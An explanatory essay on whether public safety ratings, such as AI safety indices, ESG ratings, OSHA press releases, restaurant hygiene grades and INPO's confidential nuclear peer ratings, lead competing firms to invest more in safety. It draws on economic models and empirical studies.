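# Can public safety rankings make competing firms safer?

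## Why competing firms underinvest in safety and what a ranking changes

A safety rating is an outside assessment of a firm's safety practices or results. Crash-test organisations award stars to cars, public agencies grade hospitals, and a nuclear industry body rates power stations, sharing the ratings with chief executives but not the public. Supporters hope that a bad rating will embarrass managers, reach the board of directors and push rivals to compete on safety.

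Raters report their results as relative rankings or absolute grades. A relative ranking orders firms against each other, so it does not change if they all improve or decline equally. An absolute grade measures each firm against a fixed standard, so all of them can pass or fail. AI companies now receive both. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades nine of them from A to F against absolute standards in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and also announces which have moved up or down the ranking. A newer index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), scores individual models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

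### Who pays for a careful month

Suppose a firm spends one more month testing a product before selling it. The firm pays for the whole month in wages and lost sales, but much of the benefit goes to the people the product would otherwise have hurt. Economists call harm of this kind an externality. The textbook case, which the management scholar Michael Lenox (2003) uses in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, is a factory that pollutes a river and does not pay for the damage to fisheries downstream. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI developers likewise have least reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

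An externality would make a firm careless about safety even if it had no competitors. Competition adds a separate motive, because a firm that delays a product for a month to make it safer loses sales to its rivals. An industry can therefore end up less safe than every firm in it would like, since each firm would accept the delay if all the others did but doesn't want to delay alone.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two motives separately. In Gan's model, three AI labs divide their computing power among serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. A lab that reaches more advanced AI earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stood to gain, and each lab considers only its own share of that loss. In the model, racing labs take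 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months, so the labs race far faster than is good for them, even without counting the public's losses.

When Gan removes the contest for the prize but keeps the externality, more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears. That figure is not reliable, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the assumed racing speed, and the contest therefore absorbs whatever the other motives cannot explain. The result also depends on the order of removal, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. Still, if the prize is even half of the problem, a rating that only makes executives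 feel worse about the harm they cause will not address that half. The rating has to change what winning is worth, by making careless firms lose customers, staff or permission to operate.

None of this means that competition always erodes safety. If it did, airlines and drug companies would be far more dangerous than they are. Amanda Askell, in the talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, lists the ordinary forces that make safe products pay: customers' choices, liability law and regulation. Trouble starts where these are too weak, for instance because outsiders cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. The competing sellers generally spend more on safety than would maximise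 the industry's profits. The provider at the top may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety that it creates. (Maximum industry profit is a low bar, of course, and clearing it does not make the sellers safe enough for the public.)

### Shared fate and free riding

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide's shares fell, and Lenox recounts that shares of other chemical companies with no connection to the plant fell too. Firms have a shared fate when one firm's accident seriously harms all its competitors. Shared fate gives each firm a selfish interest in how carefully the others work, and it is the usual reason an industry starts inspecting itself.

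Shared fate also tempts firms to free ride. If the public judges the industry as a whole, a firm that spends nothing on safety still benefits from the reputation its competitors' spending built. The temptation is hard to resist because a firm's own spending does little to improve that shared reputation.

Even without a rating, a shared danger can lead competing firms to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that continually choose how fast to develop a technology, where a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is low relative to the profits at stake, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning. If the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm pauses to let safety catch up. In between, either pattern can hold, and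 the size of the danger does not determine which one does. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Outside scrutiny is therefore useful to the firms themselves, however the public responds to it.

### Ratings, codes and compulsory figures

People often use "transparency" or "self-regulation" to refer to four different arrangements. In a public rating, an outside body publishes its marks for anyone to read. In a peer rating, an industry's own body shows its marks to members but not to the public. A voluntary standard is a code of practice that firms adopt without any legal requirement. It describes what a firm should do but contains no marks, so somebody else has to check whether the firm does it. Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to publish certain figures, which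 readers judge for themselves. Lenox's example is the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database of toxic emissions from manufacturing plants.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary standard that creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems. A voluntary standard is different from an absolute grade or mandated disclosure, but the three are easy enough to combine. A rater could use the accord's four layers as the fixed standard for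 an absolute grade, and mandated disclosure could supply the evidence.

### The audiences for a rating

A rating has no effect until somebody acts on it. Lenox sorts outsiders by whether they can judge how well a firm performs and whether they can tell it apart from its competitors. Those who can do neither attack more or less at random, usually targeting the largest and most visible company, and careful firms take the blame along with careless ones. A careful firm cannot easily avoid this by publishing its own figures, because outsiders have no figures from its rivals to compare them with, and the disclosure may give activists more to attack. A rating that covers the whole industry lets outsiders make that comparison.

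Customers have a strong reason to act on a safety ranking only when they are the people at risk. Drivers care about crash tests for this reason, but the buyer of a chemical may never go near the plant that makes it. Investors can sell shares in a firm if they expect lawsuits or a shutdown, and insurers can charge it more or refuse to cover it. Regulators can inspect the worst performers first. They can also threaten new rules, which Lenox treats as the most obvious pressure behind self-regulation.

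Staff matter most where skilled people are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that recruits often choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in it. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, but he explains specifically how a firm's reputation can influence a rival's decisions, which most praise of "reputational pressure" does not.

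Directors are the audience with the most direct power over a chief executive. Board-level attention means that safety results reach the chief executive and directors in a form they must answer for, such as a poor mark that the chief executive has to explain to the board, rather than a paragraph in a long annual report. The last audience is peers, the executives of competing firms. Their opinion may sting more than a newspaper's because they know the work and, under shared fate, could be hurt by another firm's carelessness.

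Directors, insurers and peers can act on a rating sent to them privately, but customers, job candidates and most investors need it to be published. Much of the disagreement between supporters of public ratings and supporters of peer ratings is about which group they expect to make firms safer.

### A two-firm example

An invented example shows why the form of the rating matters. Two firms each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 6. If both are fast, each earns 4. If only one is fast, it earns 8 and the careful firm earns 2. These figures are the firms' own profits and exclude harm to outsiders.

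Without a rating, a firm always earns more by going fast. It earns 8 instead of 6 if its rival is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival is fast. Both firms therefore go fast and earn 4, although each would earn 6 if both were careful.

The example now includes a rater and an audience that makes a badly rated firm lose 3. The table gives one firm's earnings under two versions of the penalty.

| The firm's choice | The rival's choice | No rating | Lose 3 for ranking below the rival | Lose 3 for failing an absolute grade |
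|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | Careful | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Careful | Fast | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast | Fast | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Under the relative ranking, a firm with a careful rival does better to be careful too, because 6 beats 5. "Both careful" is now stable, but so is "both fast", because the ranking doesn't penalize tied firms and a firm that slows down alone drops from 4 to 2. The ranking has turned a conflict into what the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls a coordination problem, in which individual and collective interests mostly align. That is progress, but it doesn't get the firms out of "both fast" if they start there. Going fast gains a firm 2 whatever its rival does, and the ranking's penalty of 3 applies only if the rival is careful. So a firm will choose to be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful.

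With an absolute grade, a firm's best choice no longer depends on its rival's. If both firms are fast, both fail and each keeps 1, so "careful" is the better choice whether the rival is careful (6 rather than 5) or fast (2 rather than 1). A careful firm with a fast rival is still badly off, but it would gain nothing by going fast too.

This assumes that the rater notices every failure. If the rater notices with probability *p*, a fast firm expects to lose 3*p*, so the grade deters it only when 3*p* exceeds the 2 it gains from going fast, or when *p* exceeds 2/3. If a harsher audience raises the penalty to 6, *p* need only exceed 1/3. If the penalty is 2 or less, even a perfect rater deters nobody. The relative ranking deters a fast firm only if the rater is equally observant and the firm's rival is careful.

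In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a race. In every round, each player chose between a safe step and an unsafe step that took them 50 percent further and paid more. Unsafe steps raised a player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful under the higher ceiling, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 percent. The best predictor of an unsafe step was that the opponent had just taken one. Players who had fallen behind also seemed readier to take risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and players in an experiment may not behave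 like company boards. But copying the rival is the behaviour that keeps two firms stuck at "both fast" under a relative ranking.

### What divides the positions

The example depends on a rater who measures the right thing, an audience that imposes the penalty, and a standard that doesn't change. Disagreements about safety ratings are mostly about whether these conditions can be met, and in particular whether the rating changes real risk, whether it needs sanctions behind it, and who controls the standard.

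A firm can game a ranking by raising its score without reducing the risk that the score is meant to track. Honest efforts to improve a score can also leave most of the risk in place. In Gan's model, which uses illustrative inputs, forcing every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed share, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. A shared rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1 percent. A rater who graded those labs on the computing power they devote to safety would record a large improvement even though most of the danger remained.

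Andrew King, who studied the chemical industry's voluntary programme with Lenox, argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that an effective scheme needs above all a direct way to punish firms that do not comply. King adds that an industry association that punishes its members may break antitrust law, which bars competitors from combining to restrict competition. Others think that shame before the public or before peers is enough, and that firms will stop being candid with a rater that can punish them.

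Firms that set their own safety standard know the most about their hazards, but they also gain from an easy test. Competitors may lower a standard, or decline to exceed it, by agreement or tacit understanding (collusive softening). The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, which could produce strict rules or lenient ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be permitted to police itself, and observes that Amodei, who proposes to slow the race, runs the company that is winning it. An outside rater does not have this conflict of interest, but often has to rely on what the firms choose to disclose.

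## The case that public ratings make firms safer

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that the institute grades AI companies to give them a reason to improve, not to shame anybody. He hoped that executives would treat the grades as universities treat the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. A university president may resent the ranking but will want a better place next year as long as applicants and newspapers pay attention to it.

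Sociologists have studied how those rankings affected American law schools. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) summarises the work of Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland, who interviewed administrators, employers and alumni. Law schools at first denounced the rankings, but applicants and employers valued them as a way to compare schools, and a school that ignored its position risked losing both. So the schools tried to raise their positions, sometimes in ways that did students little obvious good. Most of this is encouraging for supporters of safety ratings, since a magazine with no authority over law schools changed how they behaved without their consent. Less encouragingly, schools put effort into the ranking instead of teaching, and hospital report cards have raised the same worry.

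The people who first rated companies on social responsibility had similar hopes. KLD Research & Analytics began rating large American companies in the early 1990s, for investors who wanted to know which were good corporate citizens. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, the management scholars Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos quote a KLD founder, Peter Kinder, who said the aim was to make corporations more accountable. Another founder, Steven Lydenberg, hoped that companies without a favourable mark would work to earn one. KLD's environmental marks are a good test of that hope because researchers can compare them with the pollution figures that companies must report by law.

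### Why the worst firms might improve most

*Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) describes how a bad rating could reduce pollution. The rating threatens what sociologists call the firm's legitimacy, the general assumption that it behaves acceptably. A firm that loses its legitimacy may face boycotts and closer attention from regulators, and business partners may distance themselves, which encourages others to do the same. Managers who are embarrassed by the rating or fear these consequences look for a way to improve it.

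They also need to be able to raise it at a reasonable cost. Firms with the worst records usually haven't yet made the cheapest improvements. They can copy competitors or buy existing equipment, whereas a firm that is already clean may need new technology to get any cleaner. Sharkey and Bromley give examples of cheap fixes from companies' reports to the US government. An electronics firm reduced its lead emissions by replacing its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18. A chemicals company sent shift supervisors round every four hours to look for leaks.

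Chatterji and Toffel tested this account on more than 650 American firms. Simply comparing rated and unrated firms would mislead, because raters may pick firms that are already improving or already notorious. KLD extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest companies in a broad index of American shares in 2001, and to the other 2,000 in 2003. This expansion avoided the problem because KLD chose the companies for their size, not their environmental record, and the companies had no say. The researchers measured emissions using the Toxic Release Inventory, a database with compulsory reporting. Newly rated firms with a poor environmental mark later reduced their emissions more than firms with a better mark or none. Among the poorly rated firms, those with cheaper fixes available improved most. In the version published in 2010, Chatterji and Toffel also found larger improvements among poorly rated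 firms in heavily regulated industries.

This is the main source for the claim that low-rated firms respond most, and later work makes that claim look less secure. Sharkey and Bromley studied the same expansion of KLD's ratings, using 252 firms between 2000 and 2004. They also found that firms with poor marks cut emissions relative to unrated firms, but so did firms with good, mixed or neutral marks, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance. Most firms in the better group had neutral marks, so the result is weak evidence about the very best firms. Perhaps much of the effect comes from firms knowing they are being watched, and the embarrassment of a bad mark adds less than supporters of ratings think.

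The size of the effect is even harder to establish. Taken at face value, Sharkey and Bromley's estimate is that poorly rated firms cut emissions by 83 percent relative to unrated ones, which is a large effect to expect from a rating in an investors' database. They measure emissions as the logarithm of pounds released plus one, and on that scale a firm that cuts its emissions to zero has a very large influence on the average. Suppose that five poorly rated firms each start at 7,000 pounds a year, roughly the middle of the sample on this scale. If one stops emitting entirely and the other four change nothing, the average logarithm falls by almost 1.8, which the usual conversion turns into a reduction of 83 percent, although total emissions fall by only 20 percent. There is no evidence that this is what happened, but because it could have, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than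 its size.

### When competitors have ratings too

Sharkey and Bromley mainly wanted to know whether a rating affects firms other than the one rated. They identified each firm's competitors by comparing the product descriptions in companies' annual filings, then calculated what share of those competitors KLD had rated. Across the whole sample, rated firms cut their emissions more when more of their competitors were rated, but unrated firms did not respond to their competitors' ratings.

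The result for unrated firms changes when industries are separated by how heavily they are regulated. In heavily regulated industries, which here include mining, oil, paper, chemicals, metals and utilities, unrated firms also cut emissions as more of their competitors were rated. Their emissions fell by an estimated 7 percent or so for each additional percentage point of competitors with a rating, but this figure comes from the same logarithmic scale and is probably too large. Unrated firms in less regulated industries showed no detectable response.

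A firm without a rating may respond because it expects to get one soon. Sharkey and Bromley compare this with employers who raised wages to keep unions out. Managers also meet at trade associations and copy each other, and ratings show them which firms are worth copying. These reasons could apply in any industry, yet the effect appears only under heavy regulation. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings influence firms because customers, competitors or regulators might react to them, and they advise policymakers to use ratings to complement regulation, not to replace it.

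Having rated competitors made a difference to poorly rated firms only where regulation was heavy or competition intense. In the competitive markets, poorly rated firms polluted more than unrated firms when an average share of their competitors, about a quarter, had ratings. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that these firms may have put sales ahead of the environment. They cut their emissions only as more of their competitors were rated. One reason could be that customers who want to leave a badly rated firm need to know which of its rivals is better. This evidence is thin, resting on roughly 70 of the 854 yearly observations, but it is a reason for a rater in a competitive industry to cover every serious competitor from the start.

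Firms report these emissions themselves, so a reported reduction might not be real. Sharkey and Bromley checked whether the reductions were smaller in states with more frequent inspections, where a false report is riskier, and found they were not. This is mildly reassuring, but the inspection figures date from 2009, five years after the emissions data end, and the check uses the state where each firm has its headquarters, which may not be where it pollutes.

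### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Better evidence comes from American workplaces. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who directed the agency, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

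OSHA did not announce the penalty threshold for issuing press releases, so employers could not try to stay just below it. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that it is more likely to appear in the local paper. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this difference in publicity to study other employers nearby. He found that they complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries after a press release about another employer.

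An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gives the calculation. It counts the violations that OSHA inspections found over the next three years at facilities in the same sector as the penalised employer and within five kilometres of it. Facilities near an employer just above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations than facilities near an employer just below. But OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations. That is a 73 percent reduction from the comparison facilities' average of 2.36.

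Earlier researchers estimated that an OSHA inspection leads to 28 to 48 percent fewer violations when inspectors return to the same facility. A press release about a neighbour therefore seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection does. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) puts the press release's effect at about 50 percent larger, using the higher estimate for inspections.

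Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft's estimate was 40 or more, but it left out facilities that OSHA never inspected and any more than five kilometres away, and Johnson warned that it was probably a large underestimate. The effect weakens with distance, but Johnson (2022) reports in slides from a later talk that facilities within 50 kilometres improved 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. Facilities in other sectors did not respond at any distance, which makes it less likely that a general local trend explains the result. When Johnson repeated the test with invented thresholds, the effect disappeared.

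Injuries matter more than violations, but the draft's evidence on them is weaker. Johnson counted the inspections that OSHA makes after a worker's death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Over three years there were 0.13 fewer of these inspections among facilities near an employer just above the threshold, a reduction equal to 47 percent of the comparison group's average. That reduction is too large to be literally true. If crossing the threshold caused only about a quarter of these employers to receive a press release, each press release would have to prevent more serious accidents than the comparison group had. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and such estimates tend to be too large. It supports the idea that real danger fell, but it is not a reliable measure of how much.

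The neighbouring employers may have feared losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer one week after a press release about it. Michaels recalled company lawyers saying that their clients worried more about a press release than a fine. Johnson's own data suggest that pressure from workers mattered. After a press release about a neighbour, employers improved substantially where unions were strong, whether or not their own staff belonged to one, but did not improve at all where unions were weak. Johnson infers that publicity helps workers only if they have the bargaining power to use it.

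The press releases may instead have just reminded managers that OSHA exists and imposes fines. Johnson tested a version of this idea by looking at which rules the neighbours started to obey. If they were learning what inspectors currently cared about, they should have improved most on the violations described in the press release, but they improved at least as much on others. A more general fear of inspectors could still explain the improvement. It could also explain the difference between strong and weak unions, because a union can help workers complain to OSHA as well as bargain with their employer.

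Johnson's comparison separates the effect of publicity from the size of the fine, since employers on both sides of the threshold paid similar amounts. But the publicity was about a fine from an agency that could inspect any employer who read the article, whereas a nonprofit that gives a company a D has no inspectors. Neither OSHA nor KLD ranked firms. OSHA publicised any employer whose fine was above a fixed threshold, and KLD graded each firm on whether it had particular strengths or causes for concern. The law schools are the only case so far in which firm-like organisations responded to their rank.

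The press releases seem to have worked especially well on the most careless facilities, since the proportional reduction in violations was largest where counts were high. They offered nothing to employers with excellent records, because OSHA did not write press releases about those employers.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years the favourite example of a successful public rating was the hygiene card in a restaurant window. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades in January 1998. Five years later the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that restaurants' inspection scores had risen, that customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. They concluded that the cards had made restaurants cleaner.

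Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the hospital figure in 61 percent of the debates the researchers could identify.

Ho and colleagues came to re-examine the original study while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They wanted to use hospital admissions as an outcome, but calculated that admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20 percent drop would be hard to detect. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, where the original study had used 1995 to 1999.

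The longer record includes the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history, which struck Southern California before the county introduced its cards. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the original data begin. Northern California escaped the outbreak, so a comparison with the whole state makes the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the cards. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, they found the same "effect".

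Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply under the same title. They confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. As one explanation, they suggested that the benefits of the cards had spread to neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho answered this in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019). Their version of the original calculation gives a drop of about 27 percent both in Los Angeles where the cards were compulsory and in the rest of Southern California in 1999. If the cards had caused both drops, the benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, and then spread gradually. Instead, the drop appeared everywhere in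 the first quarter of 1998. The cards would also have had to affect restaurants across ten counties and 55,000 square miles. A failure in the food supply explains the pattern much more easily, and investigators had traced the outbreak mainly to one large egg ranch, which produced about 4.5 million eggs in six months.

Ho's side has the stronger argument about the hospital figure. Both sides now agree that Los Angeles and its southern neighbours followed similar trends, and adding two earlier years of data removes the apparent benefit. But Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the rise in inspection scores or the change in customers' behaviour, and they say they have no evidence against either, so restaurants may well have become cleaner.

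If the dirtiest kitchens did respond to the cards, there was still no measurable fall in serious illness. Even a spotless restaurant with the best grade could receive contaminated eggs, and the inspector's score, which measured the kitchen, would not reveal them. A safety rating can therefore identify the most careful firms and still miss a danger that comes from their suppliers.

### What a good mark does

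Ratings may even make the best firms worse. KLD's early ratings covered philanthropy as well as the environment, and KLD labelled a company "generous" if it gave at least 1.5 percent of pretax profits to charity. Lewis and Carlos found that in the early 1990s, companies with this label cut their giving by about 25 percent, from an average of more than 2 percent of profits to about 1.5 percent. Companies below the line, whose behaviour Lydenberg had hoped to change, did not respond.

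The companies rated as generous probably didn't cut their giving just because an unusually generous year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, since the gap between the two groups had lasted for many years before the ratings began. Lewis and Carlos think that the label embarrassed managers in front of shareholders. The prevailing view at the time was that a company should maximise returns to its shareholders, and a favourable rating publicised that it was giving their money away. Financial analysts and institutional investors did later penalise companies with favourable ratings, although they reacted more slowly than the companies themselves.

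Average giving fell almost exactly to the pass mark, possibly because companies that knew the threshold decided 1.5 percent was enough. If firms are doing only enough to pass, a safety rater can raise the pass mark or add higher grades above it. But higher grades will make the problem worse if firms are hiding their good conduct from investors. Shareholders have more reason to welcome a good mark for safety than for charity, because an accident can cost them a great deal. Even so, when firms are racing to sell a product first, investors might well take top marks for caution as a sign that a firm is slow.

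In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues also found reluctance among top performers, in this case restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona. The county introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and restaurants agreed to post their grades online after only 58 percent of later inspections. The better A-grade restaurants were less likely to post their grades than the weaker A-grade ones. The researchers interpret this as countersignalling, in which a restaurant with an excellent reputation shows confidence by not advertising its A, while one that barely earned an A displays it. This need not make restaurants any less hygienic. But a rater who relies on volunteers may have trouble recruiting the best firms as well as the worst, which is an argument for rating every firm whether or not it volunteers.

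The companies that failed KLD's charity test also help explain why polluters behaved differently. A polluter with a poor mark could mend leaks or waste less material, and some of these changes saved money, but a company can only give more to charity by spending more. A low-ranked AI company faces both kinds of demand. It can write a missing safety policy in a few weeks, but it loses sales if it delays a model for further tests. A rater who gives similar credit for both should expect companies mostly to write policies.

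## The case for confidential peer ratings given to chief executives

A company that can satisfy a distant rater by writing a policy has more trouble satisfying engineers who spend two weeks inside its plant. Since the early 1980s, the companies that run America's nuclear power stations have admitted teams of such engineers from the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO grades every station and shows the grades to chief executives but not to the public.

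Utilities founded INPO in December 1979 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core had melted that March. A presidential inquiry had called for strict federal standards, but it had also told the industry to set and police its own. Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since it was founded. INPO cannot make legally binding rules. That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

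### Why operators agreed to police one another

The best-known explanation, from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is that the utilities shared a fate. Officials told Rees that before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had acted as if it were on its own. They learned from the accident that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin the prospects of the best-run one, because neither voters nor the government would treat a meltdown as one company's failure. Careful operators could therefore protect themselves by watching careless ones. The operators agreed on what responsible conduct meant and pressed one another to live up to it, an arrangement Rees calls communitarian regulation.

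Nuclear plant owners also had a financial stake in each other's safety. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, points out that under liability law, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute.

Shared fate explains why each operator wanted the others inspected, but not why each accepted inspection itself instead of free riding. James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, gives part of the explanation in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). He credits a single strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. Even so, according to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it emerged with more authority from a review by senior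 executives. Besides fearing each other's accidents, the utilities hoped that policing themselves would spare them tighter regulation by the NRC.

### From the inspection to the boardroom

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes INPO's inspections in detail because the commission wanted oil companies to learn from them. A team of about 20 studies a plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site. Roughly a third are permanent INPO staff, another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest work for other utilities and join for that inspection only. They look at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watch the plant's operators work in a simulator. INPO doesn't write its reports as checklists because it thinks that would encourage people to tick boxes.

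The team then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the chief executive receives a numerical rating and a formal report of strengths and areas for improvement. The team often adds spoken comments, more intuitive than the report, about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance.

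In 1983 INPO gave chief executives a set of indicators for each station, including how fully the station took part in INPO's programmes and one overall judgement of its performance. INPO then began to give each chief executive an overall judgement in private after every evaluation. This judgement eventually became a number from 1, for excellent, to 5, which means that the margin of nuclear safety is substantially smaller than it should be and triggers a shutdown. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s. By about 2010, roughly 40 percent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4.

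Each rating is an absolute grade against INPO's standards, which keep rising. INPO reports that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed fairly constant even though the standards rose substantially. A plant that did not improve would therefore have received a worse rating over time. Rising standards avoid the problem with KLD's rating for charitable giving, where generous companies gradually reduced their giving to a threshold that never changed. However, INPO gives more than four-fifths of its members one of the two best grades. It may be grading them leniently, and outsiders cannot check.

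Each year, usually in November, the chief executives meet in a private room and INPO's president tells them the grade of every site. A chief executive whose site has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Others with low grades usually describe what they are doing about them, and their peers may offer to lend experienced staff. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the stations with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. The meeting also turns the absolute grades into a relative ranking, since everyone there can see who came last. The Deepwater Horizon commission quotes one chief executive as saying that this draws the attention of all the industry's leaders to whoever is doing badly.

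After the exit meeting, the utility commits to specific corrective actions, and later teams check whether they worked. If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO had never suspended a member when it described this procedure in 2007, but it had helped force out the managers of Philadelphia Electric, whose plant the NRC had already shut.

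The grade also affects what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage to plants and interruptions in their output, charges sites less if INPO rates them highly. Membership of INPO is voluntary in law, but a utility that left would have to show the insurer how it would arrange equally good oversight, and would risk losing the insurance it needs to keep operating. No utility had tried this by 2011.

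### Who may read the findings

INPO's secrecy has several exceptions. The table combines the arrangements described by INPO, the Deepwater Horizon commission and congressional auditors.

| Audience | What it can see |
|---|---|
| The utility's own chief executive | The full report, the grade and the team's spoken comments |
| Other chief executives | Every site's grade |
| The mutual insurer | Reports and grades, at INPO's office |
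| NRC inspectors based at the plant | The report, without taking a copy |
| Staff at other plants | Lessons from the inspection, without the site's name |
| The public | Neither the report nor the grade |

INPO officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, that they expected plant staff and managers to be less open if the reports were public, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). A utility that had to answer to the public would become defensive and might do only what the law required. INPO's reports also concentrate on where a plant falls short of a very demanding standard, so an untrained reader could easily mistake a good plant for a dangerous one.

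INPO's argument is plausible, because an inspector who has two weeks to understand a nuclear plant depends heavily on what the staff volunteer, and the spoken comments at the exit meeting would probably disappear first if a newspaper could print them. But INPO's officials were defending their own arrangement and offered no comparison with a scheme that publishes its findings. The table also counts against the strongest version of their argument, because plant staff already know that their words may reach an insurer who can raise the premium and a regulator who can close the plant, and INPO still considers them candid.

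One compromise would be to publish the grades but keep the findings private. In 1985, a review that the utilities had commissioned recommended something similar, that INPO name the plants with excellent performance and those needing special attention, but the industry refused. INPO's argument that confidentiality encourages candour is weaker here, because a published grade need not reveal who told the inspectors what. But a chief executive might still argue harder over a grade that customers and journalists were going to see.

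Critics say the secrecy hides danger from the people who live near the plants. Gunter (2019), who works for the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, calls INPO a "shadow regulator" and objects to the NRC's proposal to inspect less and rely more on the industry's assessments of itself. INPO's evaluations, unlike the NRC's inspections, leave no public record. An earlier Los Angeles Times article, *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, reports that the campaign group Public Citizen compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. It found a range of operational problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed.

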